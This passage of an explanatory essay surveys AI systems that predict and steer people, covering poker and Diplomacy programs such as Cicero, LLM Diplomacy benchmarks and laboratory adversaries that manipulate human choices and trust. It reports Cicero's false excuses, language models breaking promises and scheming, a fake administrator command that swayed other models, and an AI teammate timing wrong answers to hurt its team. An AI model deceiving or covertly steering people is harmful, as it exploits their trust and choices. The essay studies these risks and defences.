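As in matching pennies, the exploiter can be exploited in return. Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors seems to play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to play paper every time, which wins an average of 0.25 a round. If the opponent notices and switches to scissors, always playing paper loses 1 a round.

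Restricted Nash response, a method developed by poker researchers at the University of Alberta, is a compromise. The program assumes that its estimate of the opponent is right with probability *p*, and that otherwise the opponent plays whatever hurts the program most. It then chooses the strategy with the best average result under that assumption. This example has three possible answers.

| Strategy | Average win if the estimate is right | Worst average loss | Best when *p* is |
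|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper and scissors equally | 0 | 0 | below 67% |
| Rock one-third, paper two-thirds | 0.17 | 0.33 | 67% to 89% |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1.00 | above 89% |

The middle strategy earns two-thirds of the maximum profit with one-third of the maximum risk, so a cautious exploiter can do well when its model is uncertain.

Safe exploitation, which Sandholm developed with Sam Ganzfried, goes further by ensuring that the program doesn't lose overall on average. The program risks only what its opponent has already given away through mistakes. Suppose a player may also forfeit a round by paying the other player 0.50, which is always a mistake because choosing at random loses nothing on average. After two forfeits, the program has gained 1. It can then play paper with certainty for one round, or use the middle strategy for three, without its expected total falling below zero.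 Lucky wins don't count because they don't come from the opponent's mistakes. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, no choice gives anything away to a player who chooses at random, so the program would never have anything to risk.

The professionals had little success in exploiting Pluribus. They could study its habits for all twelve days, yet its winnings stayed fairly steady. Brown and Sandholm contrast this with the programs that beat top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. People learned to beat those programs with more experience, and Brown and Sandholm suggest that the programs were vulnerable because their training did not guarantee an equilibrium.

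### Diplomacy depends on conventions

Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling a European power just before the First World War. The board has 34 supply centres, and a player wins by holding 18. On each turn, the players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time. One player's unit can support another player's attack, so most progress depends on help from someone who is free to break their promise.

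In a game like this, a strategy that works perfectly with copies of itself can fail with people. Driving on either side of the road is safe if everyone does it, but a driver who learned on the left may crash in a country that drives on the right. Diplomacy players have similar conventions. In the version without messages, ordering a unit to support a neighbour's unit that nobody is attacking has no tactical use, but experienced players read it as an offer of friendship. A program that has played only against copies of itself has no reason to learn that signal, and may have developed others that people don't understand.

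In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report that one self-play program was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. But it did poorly with several human players, even in games without messages, because it hadn't learned what potential allies would expect.

Simply imitating people isn't enough either. Networks trained to copy human moves tend to play worse than the people they copy, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). A method called piKL combines imitation with planning. It assumes that each player chooses a policy π, meaning a probability for each possible set of orders, to maximise

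*u*(π) − λ × *D*(π‖τ),

where *u*(π) is the average result the policy would bring, τ is the policy that an imitation network predicts for a human player, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number λ sets the penalty for straying from human play. With the other players' policies held fixed, the solution gives each action *a* a probability proportional to

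τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ),

where *Q*(*a*) is the expected result of that action.

Suppose people in a given position attack 80% of the time and retreat 20% of the time, although retreating is worth 0.1 more. When λ is 1, the formula predicts a retreat 22% of the time, almost the same as the human rate. When λ is 0.1 it predicts 40%, and when λ is 0.01 it predicts more than 99.9%, as if the player cared only about the result. An action that people almost never take remains unlikely unless its advantage is large compared with λ.

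*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tested these predictions on 226 human games without messages. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted people's moves as well as the imitation network did and played much better. With λ at 0.001, it still beat searches that had no human anchor, by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. So simulated players could be more sensible without being less realistic, presumably because real players pursue their own interests too.

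Adding the same idea to self-play produced Diplodocus, Meta's program for the version of Diplomacy without messages. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, Meta's program for the full game, describes Diplodocus's style in *AI Finds A Way*. As Germany, it built fleets instead of the usual armies and left its border with France weak. Most French players still didn't attack, because they thought a naval Germany was no threat. In another game, Diplodocus entered Zijlstra's territory, then repeatedly supported his units until he trusted it enough to leave himself exposed. Then it attacked. It may not have planned the betrayal from the start, since attacking could have become the best move once he was exposed. Either way, the support won his trust because he interpreted it as a human player would.

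### How Cicero combined planning with conversation

Meta introduced Cicero in 2022 to play the full game of Diplomacy, including written negotiation. Meta had records of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy, and 40,408 of those games included messages, almost 13 million in total. It trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters on the messages and connected the model to a separate planning program.

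On each turn, the planner first predicts every player's orders from the board and from Cicero's conversation with that player. It then uses piKL to adjust these predictions towards what would benefit each player, and looks for Cicero's best response. In one example, Cicero plays France and has offered England a truce. If England agrees, the planner predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw its fleet, and Cicero pulls back as well. If England replies angrily, the planner predicts about a 90% chance of an attack, and Cicero stays to defend. If England agrees but asks Cicero to abandon two key territories, Cicero withdraws its fleet and keeps its armies where they are.

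The language model then writes a message to fit the plan, which includes the orders Cicero intends to give and those it seeks from the other player. To choose the other player's orders, the planner picks the ones that are best for Cicero from those the person is reasonably likely to accept. Cicero is therefore using prediction directly to steer people, although its suggestions often benefit both sides. Finally, filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would help an opponent. Experts judged 93% of a sample of unfiltered messages consistent with the plan, and 37% notably better than an average player's.

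Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. An even split between seven players would give each 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game, and second of the 19 with at least five. The other players did not know that any particular game included a program, and only one mentioned suspecting this, in a chat after a game.

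Unlike the poker programs, Cicero needed human data. It predicted what a typical player would do after a given conversation, but did not build a profile of each opponent from past games. It also did not account for how a message might affect a relationship on later turns.

### Did it win by deception, persuasion or tactics?

Bakhtin and colleagues say they controlled Cicero's dialogue to make it "largely honest and helpful", but press reports credited it with trickery. Zijlstra's account helps explain both descriptions. When Cicero planned to betray someone, the language model wrote candidate messages that revealed the plan, so the filter rejected them all and Cicero sent nothing. On the next turn it would often apologise for not having seen the other player's message in time, presumably because people in the training data said this after a silence. The excuse was false, though no part of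 the system had planned a lie, and players often accepted it and went on cooperating.

The most detailed independent test is *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024). In each of 24 games, two to four people played against copies of Cicero, and they knew that programs were playing. They recorded their planned orders before negotiating, and marked their own lies and any incoming messages they thought were lies.

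Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Winning 20 is still unlikely to be luck. For each of the seven powers, Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than people did.

Its advantage does not seem to have come from persuasion. The researchers counted a persuasion attempt as successful if the recipient followed a suggestion that was not in their original plan.

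| Sender | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were twice as good as Cicero at changing another person's orders. But players became fairly good at recognising Cicero during a game, so some of the difference may be because they distrusted a bot. Cicero may have been more persuasive in the 2022 league, where players didn't suspect that a bot was playing.

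Cicero also did not break commitments unusually often. The researchers' software detected broken commitments in 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% of messages between people. These rates are rough because only about half of the flagged cases were real. Players nevertheless suspected a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages, but in only 7.1% of those from other people. Their suspicions were unreliable, since they correctly identified only five of the lies that people told one another.

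People lied to Cicero more often than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues give the rates as 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divide both counts by all the messages people sent. Dividing each count by the messages sent to that kind of recipient gives about 5.3% and 2.0%, which makes the rate for Cicero less than three times the rate for people, rather than about six times.

The argument that Cicero won through tactics also rests on 180 games it played against copies of itself. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The most useful form of messaging added an average of only 0.2 supply centres, and the true effect may be zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. These games show that Cicero gains little from talking to other copies of itself, which were the hardest players to persuade. A silent Cicero might still have done worse among people who were negotiating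 with each other. Testing this would require games with people in which some copies of Cicero could send messages and others could not.

Human players who negotiate more also tend to do better at Diplomacy. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics, such as reasoning, apologising and building rapport, in human games from webDiplomacy. All eight correlated positively with the number of supply centres a player gained that year, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. A program that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain supply centres was right about 61% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. But successful players may have more people to write to, so it is hard to say how much of their success came from the messages.

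The evidence suggests that Cicero won mainly through better tactics, and that it used its predictions of people to choose workable plans and keep enough allies. Deception sometimes helped, but there is little sign that it was the main reason Cicero won.

### Language models since 2025

Cicero needed a specialised planner and a large archive of human games. General language models can now play full Diplomacy without either, but most tests have been against other programs. *DipLLM* (2025) tested a fine-tuned language model against several programs, including Cicero, in games without dialogue. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) compared language models with and without a negotiation phase in games where two to five agents shared the seven powers.

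Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model in *Democratizing Diplomacy* play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral. The score combined years survived, supply centres and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, just ahead of Kimi-K2 with 40.6, while the weakest model scored 29.4. Without negotiation, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from about 0.7 to 3.1. The researchers suggest that friendly relations had made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies.

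The researchers also tracked four models' promises and found that the models broke between 35% and 51% of them. The models broke promises of neutrality least often and promises of support or joint attacks most often. The researchers interpret this as strategic betrayal, but some of it may have been incompetence, because a model that promises support and then writes the order incorrectly is counted as breaking its promise. Between 6% and 14% of general models' orders were invalid, and support orders were especially error-prone.

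In a separate test of persuasion, a model playing Turkey tried to win over six hostile powers, all played by the small model Mistral-Small. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake command from an administrator shifted the other players' attitudes more than twice as far as the best of these approaches. A human player would be unlikely to obey such a command, so the result is better evidence of a small language model's weaknesses than of an ability to manipulate people.

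The models also had different styles. An article in Every by the project's creator describes o3 scheming against the other models and Anthropic's Claude often choosing peace over victory.

Newer models appear to be better at bluffing. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), describes many games of Blood on the Clocktower between AI models, in which a secret evil team has to mislead the other players about who is on which side. Patel reports that the models carried out creative joint deceptions and uncovered each other's plots, but their long-term planning was still limited. The models were deceiving other models, which can respond differently from people. In the 2024 games, messages changed people's plans 21% of the time but changed Cicero's less than 9% of the time.

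## Laboratory tasks: steering people's choices with a model of how they learn

A program can win at poker or Diplomacy by playing well, so its victories are weak evidence that it has exploited anyone's habits. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested exploitation directly with three simple laboratory tasks. They built programs that could succeed only by changing what people chose, and tried them on more than 600 paid volunteers.

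### Practising on a stand-in for people

Learning to steer people by trial and error takes hundreds of thousands of attempts, more than volunteers can provide. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore first built a learner model, a neural network that imitates people's recorded choices, to replace volunteers in simulation.

The learner model is a recurrent network, which keeps a short list of numbers (ten in the first task) as a memory and updates it after every choice. Before each choice, the network takes in what the person did last, whether that earned a reward, and anything new on the screen, and outputs a probability for each possible action. As with the chess models, training penalises the network for giving a low probability to what the person did. A single model covers everyone and adjusts to each person only through the choices they have made so far in the session.

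The researchers then froze the learner model and trained an adversary against it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that lead to higher scores. At each step, the adversary received the learner model's memory and decided what the simulated person would experience next, such as a reward or no reward. In the first task, it scored a point whenever the learner model took the target action. Training maximised the total score for the whole session, so the adversary could give up a point early to gain several later.

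Finally, the adversary interacted with new people. The learner model updated its memory from each person's choices instead of making its own, and the adversary used that memory to decide what the person would see next.

### Two buttons with 25 rewards each

In the first experiment, people made 100 choices between two squares on a screen. After each choice they saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. They never found out what the other square would have paid. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares held a reward. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target.

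It couldn't simply pay people for choosing the target, because it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the session. Suppose someone ignores the results and chooses the target with probability *p* every time. That person can expect to collect

25*p* + 25(1 − *p*) = 25

rewards, whatever the value of *p*. Neither square is better overall, so the natural baseline is 50%.

The researchers trained the learner model on data from 484 people who did the task without an adversary. When they tested the adversary on 157 new people, those people chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with 76.4% for the learner model in simulation.

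The adversary's main tactic was to place the other square's rewards on rounds when people were unlikely to choose that square. The rules required 25 rewards on each square, but people didn't have to find them. Suppose the adversary places all 50 on rounds when the person is 90% likely to choose the target. On average, the person then finds 22.5 rewards on the target and 2.5 on the other square, or nine times as many on the target.

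This tactic depends on predictable behaviour, which the adversary produced in simulated sessions. In one session, it began by rewarding the target every time. Once the simulated player had settled on the target, the adversary rewarded it only occasionally, which saved rewards for later and barely changed the player's preference. Whenever the player strayed, the adversary briefly increased the rewards on the target. Another simulated player tended to return to the target after trying the other square and finding nothing. The adversary placed a reward on the other square immediately after each of these visits, just as the player was about to leave.

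That last tactic depends on how the individual player behaves, so the adversary tailored its rewards to individuals. The experiment doesn't show how much the tailoring helped, because it didn't include an adversary that ignored the player's choices.

### Provoking errors and building trust

In the second experiment, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common picture, such as an orange circle, and hold back when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare picture appeared in 35 of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the pictures, and it chose that order without seeing how people responded.

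Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on 770 people who saw the pictures in random order, and tested the adversary on 139 others. Average errors rose from 9.5 to 11.7, an increase of 23% but only about two extra mistakes in 350 trials. The researchers excluded anyone in either group who made 32 or more errors, which could hide part of the effect if the adversary pushed some people over the limit.

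In the original data, people became worse at holding back as the session went on. The adversary therefore put more of the rare pictures towards the end, but spread them out because a cluster would have made people more cautious. Someone who looked at the same data could have written a similar rule by hand. The experiment did not compare the adversary with such a rule, so it shows that the order of the pictures matters, but not that finding a good order requires a neural network.

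The third experiment was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units, each worth a cent, and could send any number of them to the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the adversary returned 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled sum. The person profited if the adversary returned more than a third of that sum.

Two perfectly selfish and far-sighted players would never exchange anything. The adversary has no reason to return money in the last round, so the person should send none. Returning money in the ninth round therefore can't bring the adversary more in the last, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. An adversary can profit only because real people are more trusting than such players.

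The learner model was trained on the choices of 232 people who had received random repayments and who generally invested more after a larger one. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings then played 209 new people. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone sent only 4 units in an early round, it would return as much as 9 of the resulting 12. This encouraged larger investments at little cost, since a person who sends all 20 units gives the adversary control of 60. The adversary earned significantly more than random repayments did.

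The researchers trained another adversary to minimise the gap between the two players' final earnings, and tested it on 155 people. If a person invests *x* units, the adversary can equalise that round by returning 2*x* − 10. The person ends up with

20 − *x* + (2*x* − 10) = *x* + 10,

and the adversary keeps 3*x* − (2*x* − 10), which is also *x* + 10. Larger investments therefore benefit both sides. If the investment is below 5, even returning nothing leaves the adversary with less than the person. This adversary also began by building trust with large repayments, but it later made them roughly proportional to the investments. The earnings gap was smaller than with random repayments or with the profit-maximising adversary. The researchers had changed only the score that the adversary was trying to raise.

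### When the model of people is wrong

An adversary can steer people only as well as its learner model predicts them. Dezfouli and colleagues tested this dependence using simulated players that followed Q-learning, a standard formula for learning from rewards. A Q-learner keeps an estimate *Q* of what each button is worth. After each choice, it moves the estimate for the chosen button part of the way towards the result *r*, which is 1 for a reward and 0 for none:

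new *Q* = *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*).

If α is 0.2, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a reward and falls to 0.4 without one. The Q-learner usually chooses the button with the higher estimate.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained a learner model on 1,000 Q-learners and an adversary against that model, then swapped the two adversaries. Their supplement shows that the swapped tests, like the matched ones in this table, were simulations against learner models.

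| Adversary trained to steer | Target choices by the model of people | Target choices by the model of Q-learners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Q-learners | 58.1% | 73.8% |

Both adversaries lost most of their effect against players they weren't built for. The one built for Q-learners would probably work poorly on real people too, although the researchers didn't test this. So a general theory of learning from rewards was a poor substitute for data about how people choose.

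Even if the learner model was trained on people's choices, covariate shift can make an adversary seem more effective than it would be against people. The learner model was trained on the choices of people who faced ordinary sequences of rewards. During its own training, the adversary tries unusual sequences, such as a long run of rewards followed by a long stretch without any, and the learner model can only extrapolate. Some of the learner model's predictions will be wrong, and training favours strategies for which these errors make the adversary look more successful.

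Suppose 1,000 strategies would each get people to choose the target 65% of the time, and the model's estimates contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The strategy with the highest estimate would score about 75% in simulation but only 65% with people.

Covariate shift may explain some of the drop from 76.4% in simulation to 70% with people. The researchers suggest that differences between the people they tested and those who supplied the data may also have contributed. When the simulated players in training and testing were all Q-learners, the adversary's score barely fell, from 73.8% against the learner model to 73.4% against actual Q-learners. Unusual reward sequences are therefore not a problem in themselves if the model has captured how the player learns.

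Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to reduce the risk of wild extrapolation. They also propose running the adversary on people, adding the responses to the training data, and retraining until the desired behaviour appears, which would require repeated access to people. Each of their learner models covered only one task, unlike Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on many psychology experiments.

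### A competition between models and hunches

The two-button task came from the Choice Engineering Competition, which Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), a year before the adversary experiments. Choice architecture uses psychological rules of thumb to influence decisions. Choice engineering, their term, uses a mathematical model that also predicts the size of each effect. They invited teams to use either approach to make people prefer one button while placing 25 rewards on each.

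In the static track, a team submitted a fixed list of rewards used for every player. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible lists. In the dynamic track, a team submitted a program that placed each reward based on the player's earlier choices and results. A dynamic program can reproduce any static list, so with an accurate model the best dynamic program is at least as good as the best list. The organisers planned to judge the two tracks separately.

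Before the competition, Dan and Loewenstein tried several designs on simulated Q-learners. Their rule of thumb was to put all the target button's rewards at the beginning and all the other button's rewards at the end, because first impressions tend to last. CATIE, a rival model of human choice, combines several tendencies, including inertia, following trends, and exploration.

| Design | Static | Dynamic |
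|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 55% | – |
| Optimised for Q-learners | 64% | 70% |
| Optimised for CATIE | 53% | 52% |

The right model did much better than the rule of thumb, and the wrong model did slightly worse. The competition was meant to find out which model is right for people. These results can't show that because they involve only simulated players.

The organisers recruited 3,521 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and assigned each person to one design. They assigned more people to the designs that were doing well, so they could compare the best ones more precisely.

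A hand-written rule called RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick") got the highest score. *Behind RaCaS*, a blog post by one of its designers, traces the idea to colleagues who tried out early reward lists and kept remarking that they had worked out the logic. The designers guessed that people enjoy finding a pattern and might stay with a button to keep it going.

*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the rule in detail. The player receives rewards at regular intervals while they keep choosing the target.

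| Rounds | The target pays on |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | every second choice |
| 12–25 | every third choice |
| 26–40 | every fourth choice |
| 41–60 | every fifth choice |
| 61–80 | every fourth choice |
| 81–100 | every third choice |

If the player tries the other button, the pattern stops and resumes only when the player commits to the target again. The rule mostly gives the other button a reward when the target is also about to give one, because a player who has spotted the pattern will be waiting for the target's reward and is unlikely to try the other button. Any rewards left for the other button go into the final rounds. The designers had found the same way of hiding rewards that the neural adversary learned by trial and error.

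The 262 people who faced RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time. Two nearly identical versions scored 70.4% and 69.2%. But the effect size that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report implies that individuals varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If their scores were normally distributed, roughly one person in eight would have chosen the target less than half the time.

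The neural adversary had scored 70% with 157 people. With that much variation, a gap of about 3 points between two groups of these sizes could easily be chance. The comparison also wasn't controlled, since the experiments took place at different times with different volunteers. Still, the trained model of people showed no visible advantage over intuition and informal testing on colleagues.

It is less clear whether the rule worked because people like predictable patterns. RaCaS also gave rewards early and hid the other button's rewards, and both should help even if people have no preference for patterns. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say they cannot separate the appeal of predictability from a feeling of control or a dislike of risk. Giving the same number of rewards at irregular intervals would test the explanation more directly.

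### How both sides could claim to have won

*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), by the competition's organisers and Ori Plonsky, nevertheless concludes that choice engineering was the most successful approach. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the winning schedule came from CATIE, a model Plonsky had developed with Ido Erev, and that it significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning and on intuition.

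The two conclusions are compatible if the organisers' claim is about the static track, which it almost certainly is. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say that the organisers' 2023 preprint covered that track, and report that both versions of RaCaS beat every entry in either track. The two versions' estimated leads over the best static schedule imply that this schedule scored about 65%. A model-based schedule could therefore be the best fixed list even though a hand-written rule that reacted to the player did better.

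| Design tested on people | Reacts to the player | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Neural adversary | Yes | 70% |
| RaCaS | Yes | 69.8% |
| Best static schedule | No | about 65% |
| Best static schedule by the RaCaS designers | No | about 64% |

RaCaS's 5-point lead is not a fair comparison of hunches with models, because RaCaS could react to each player and the static winner couldn't. In the organisers' simulations, reacting added 6 points. Within the static track, the winning model, CATIE, may have beaten the intuitive schedules as a group, but it didn't clearly beat the best of them. The RaCaS designers also entered a hand-made static list, and *Behind RaCaS* reports that its score of about 64% was not significantly different from CATIE's.

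The comparison with Q-learning is more informative because it tested on real people whether steering depends on having the right model. The earlier swap of adversaries had shown this only in simulation. The schedule built on the model that combined more human tendencies steered people better than the one built on Q-learning.

In the table, the neural adversary's 70% is 20 points above an even split, but only about 6 points above the result for a fixed list that two researchers wrote by hand. So most of the steering didn't require a trained network or any information about the individual player.

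### What the steering cost

People steered in this task do not necessarily collect fewer rewards than they would by choosing at random. Someone who chooses the target every time collects exactly 25 rewards, which is also the expected total for random choices. But a steered player loses the chance to do better by noticing when each button gives a reward.

People who faced RaCaS collected about 25.4 rewards on average, which was not significantly better than chance. Under the competition's other designs, the average was between 28.6 and 30.6. RaCaS therefore cost people between 3 and 5 cents each, compared with a fixed fee of 40 cents for taking part. That is a tiny amount, but it was nearly all that players could normally expect to gain by paying attention. The true cost may be slightly higher, because the other designs were also built to steer people.

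Among players who faced RaCaS, those who resisted it by choosing the target between 40% and 60% of the time collected 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for everyone else. This doesn't prove that resisting caused the gain, since more attentive players might both explore more and earn more. But resisting may have helped, because the rule left many of the other button's rewards until the final rounds, when only people still exploring could find them.

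The loss was also hard for players to notice. The less often they tried the other button, the easier it was for RaCaS to put rewards there without their seeing them. When they did try it, they usually earned no reward, so their experience supported the false belief that the target was better. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle. A player could escape it only by repeatedly testing an option that seemed worse.

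Nobody profited from these losses, because the experimenters just paid out less. But in the trust game, the adversary's earnings came from money that people had chosen to send it. Even there, the stakes were small and the adversary was anonymous. People might be more careful with their savings, although they would also rarely find out so quickly and clearly whether they had been cheated.

### Steering a partner without simulating one

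In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) used recordings of people playing a game together to train a program to influence its partner, without a learner model. The game was a simplified version of *Overcooked*, in which two players share a small kitchen. They put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it.

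For the first experiment, the researchers recorded 25 games and then changed the scoring rules. In one kitchen, for example, a soup was worth double if the program's human partner delivered it. The researchers could rescore the recorded games under the new rules, even though none of the players had been pursuing the new goal.

The program learned a value *Q* for each action in each situation, the total future score expected after taking that action. This is a more general form of Q-learning, in which value passes backwards from a good outcome to the steps that led to it. In some recordings, a player picked up a plate by mistake and put it down on a counter. In others, a player picked up a plate that happened to be nearby and used it to serve soup. If a delivery is worth 20 points and people use a nearby plate half the time, having a plate near the partner is worth about 10 points, and so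 is putting one there, even if nobody in the recordings did so on purpose.

In a test game, the program put a plate on the counter near its partner, who was carrying an onion. The partner dropped the onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. The researchers checked that this sequence did not occur in the recordings.

Learning from recordings makes covariate shift a serious danger, because the program can't try an unfamiliar action to see whether it works. Hong and colleagues used a method that adds a penalty to the training,

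ln Σ exp(*Q*(*a*)) − *Q*(recorded action),

where the sum covers every possible action *a* in that situation. Suppose there are two actions, and the program values both at 1. The penalty is then 0.69. If it raises its estimate for the action that nobody took to 3, the penalty rises to 2.13. The program can still value new combinations of familiar steps, but it has to be pessimistic about steps that the recordings don't cover.

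The researchers tested their programs with ten people in 30 games for each kitchen and method. The program outscored two that imitated the recordings and another that had trained with simulated partners.

In a second experiment, the program also estimated its partner's current strategy from recent moves. Soups made only of tomatoes were worth double, but the partner didn't know this. The program learned to block the way to the onions until its partner headed for the tomatoes, and then to return to its own work. It did better than versions that ignored the partner's strategy.

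To check whether influence explained the difference, Hong and colleagues paired each program with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. The programs then scored about the same, so the winning program was probably not just better at cooking. It might still have been better at adapting to people rather than at changing their behaviour, since a partner that never varies gives a program little to adapt to. The researchers also point out that scores rose between the first 100 steps and the last 100, but this is weaker evidence of influence because the game begins with empty pots and players can't deliver a soup straight away.

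The program steered its partners without exploiting them, since they shared in the higher scores. But the same method would work with a score that rewarded the program at its partner's expense. Hong and colleagues call this kind of influence a double-edged sword.

### Spending trust on wrong answers

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an AI teammate that damages its own team. In the experiment, 25 teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. After discussing each question, the students divided points among the four team members according to whose answer they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to members who answered correctly.

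The assistant was right 75% of the time for the first ten rounds. For the next fifteen, it chose when to answer wrongly to reduce the team's score. A wrong answer does damage only if people trust it, and it also lowers their trust in later rounds, so the assistant had to plan when to give one. If the team's most accurate player so far was also wrong, the assistant's wrong answer matched that player's.

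Musaffar and colleagues compared two models of how trust changes. One came from earlier psychological research. If the assistant has given *s* right answers and *f* wrong ones, average trust before dividing the points is

(1 + *as*) / (2 + *as* + *bf*),

where *a* and *b* are the weights that people give to successes and failures. If both weights are 1, eight right answers and two wrong ones produce a trust of 75%. If failures count three times as much, it falls to 56%. The other model was a neural network that learned from the recorded games and looked at the most recent five rounds.

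The neural network predicted the division of points best. The psychological model did worse on this measure than assuming that people divided their points equally. The attack that used the neural network also reduced scores more. Its effect was statistically significant, whereas the fall under the psychological model could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). In the version published in 2026, Musaffar et al. describe the psychological model more favourably, writing that it "does not lag too far behind".

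These results favour learning from human data, but only 12 or 13 teams faced each attack, and the two attackers also differed in how they calculated damage and how far ahead they planned. Any assistant that gives more wrong answers can be expected to hurt a team that trusts it. The experiment had no assistant that gave wrong answers at random for comparison, so it can't show how much of the damage came from predicting trust. The students learned to distrust the assistant, but only after it had lowered their scores.

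### Benefits and defences

The method that produced the fair adversary also works for groups. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate people in a multiplayer trust game, in which players could give back what they received or keep it. They then used reinforcement learning to design a way of allocating resources that maximised the group's total return. Their system encouraged real players to contribute enough to sustain the shared fund.

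George, Iyer and colleagues are looking for ways to detect harmful steering. In *Attractor Inversion*, they replace the learner model with a network of only four memory units, which is small enough to analyse directly. They use it to audit reward schedules for signs that someone designed them to influence behaviour.

People may also learn to resist, as Shannon did against his own machine. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of systems like Koster's, warns that a system trained on models of people may not withstand participants who act strategically. Participants who know what the data are for could even behave misleadingly while the system is collecting them. The volunteers in the two-button task were not told that the rewards responded to their choices, and they had only 100 choices in which to discover it.

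## Centaur and its successors: one model for many experiments

Each learner model that Dezfouli and colleagues trained covered a single task and needed data from hundreds of volunteers. A general model of human choice would save most of that work for anyone who wanted to predict or steer people in a new task. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, July 2025). They made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, on the records of 160 psychology experiments.

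### How Centaur learned from experiments

The training data, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The researchers wrote out each person's session as text, with the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose, and what happened next. In one experiment people chose between slot machines, in another they predicted the weather from tarot cards, and in a third they picked the odd one out of three objects. Putting every experiment into words allowed one model to learn from all of them.

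Special brackets in the text mark each human choice. Training penalised the model only for errors in predicting those choices, so it learned to predict what people do rather than how psychologists word their instructions.

The team left Llama's parameters unchanged and trained small additions called adapters. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a table of 8,192 × 8,192 numbers, or about 67 million. An adapter adds to this table the product of two thin tables, 8,192 × 8 and 8 × 8,192, which together hold about 131,000 numbers. In total, the adapters had 0.15% as many parameters as the original model, and training took about five days on one graphics processor.

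### What a better score means

The measure is the same penalty used for the chess models, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In one trial, lottery N offers an 80% chance of 4 points and otherwise nothing, while lottery U offers 3 points for certain. N is worth slightly more on average, but the person chose U. A model that gave U a 50% chance gets a penalty of 0.69, and one that gave it about 64% gets 0.44.

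Centaur's average penalty was 0.44 for people whose data it had not trained on, the same as a model would get by giving every choice those people made a probability of 64%. Llama without the fine-tuning scored 0.58 (equivalent to 56%), and a collection of models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks scored 0.56 (57%).

Centaur's average advantage in log-likelihood over the psychologists' models is 0.13 per choice. At that average, a particular sequence of 100 choices is *e*¹³, or about 440,000, times as probable under Centaur as under those models.

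The 64% here is not a rate of correct predictions. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes Centaur as up to 64% accurate, which matches a different result in the *Nature* paper, from an experiment where participants had to predict how another player would behave. Centaur, taking the participant's place, was right 64% of the time about human players and 35% of the time about artificial ones.

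### New people, new stories and new tasks

For the main test, the researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. Where psychologists already had a model for an experiment, Centaur beat it in all but one case. The researchers then tested Centaur on experiments that were not in the training data. The table shows average penalties, so lower is better.

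| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
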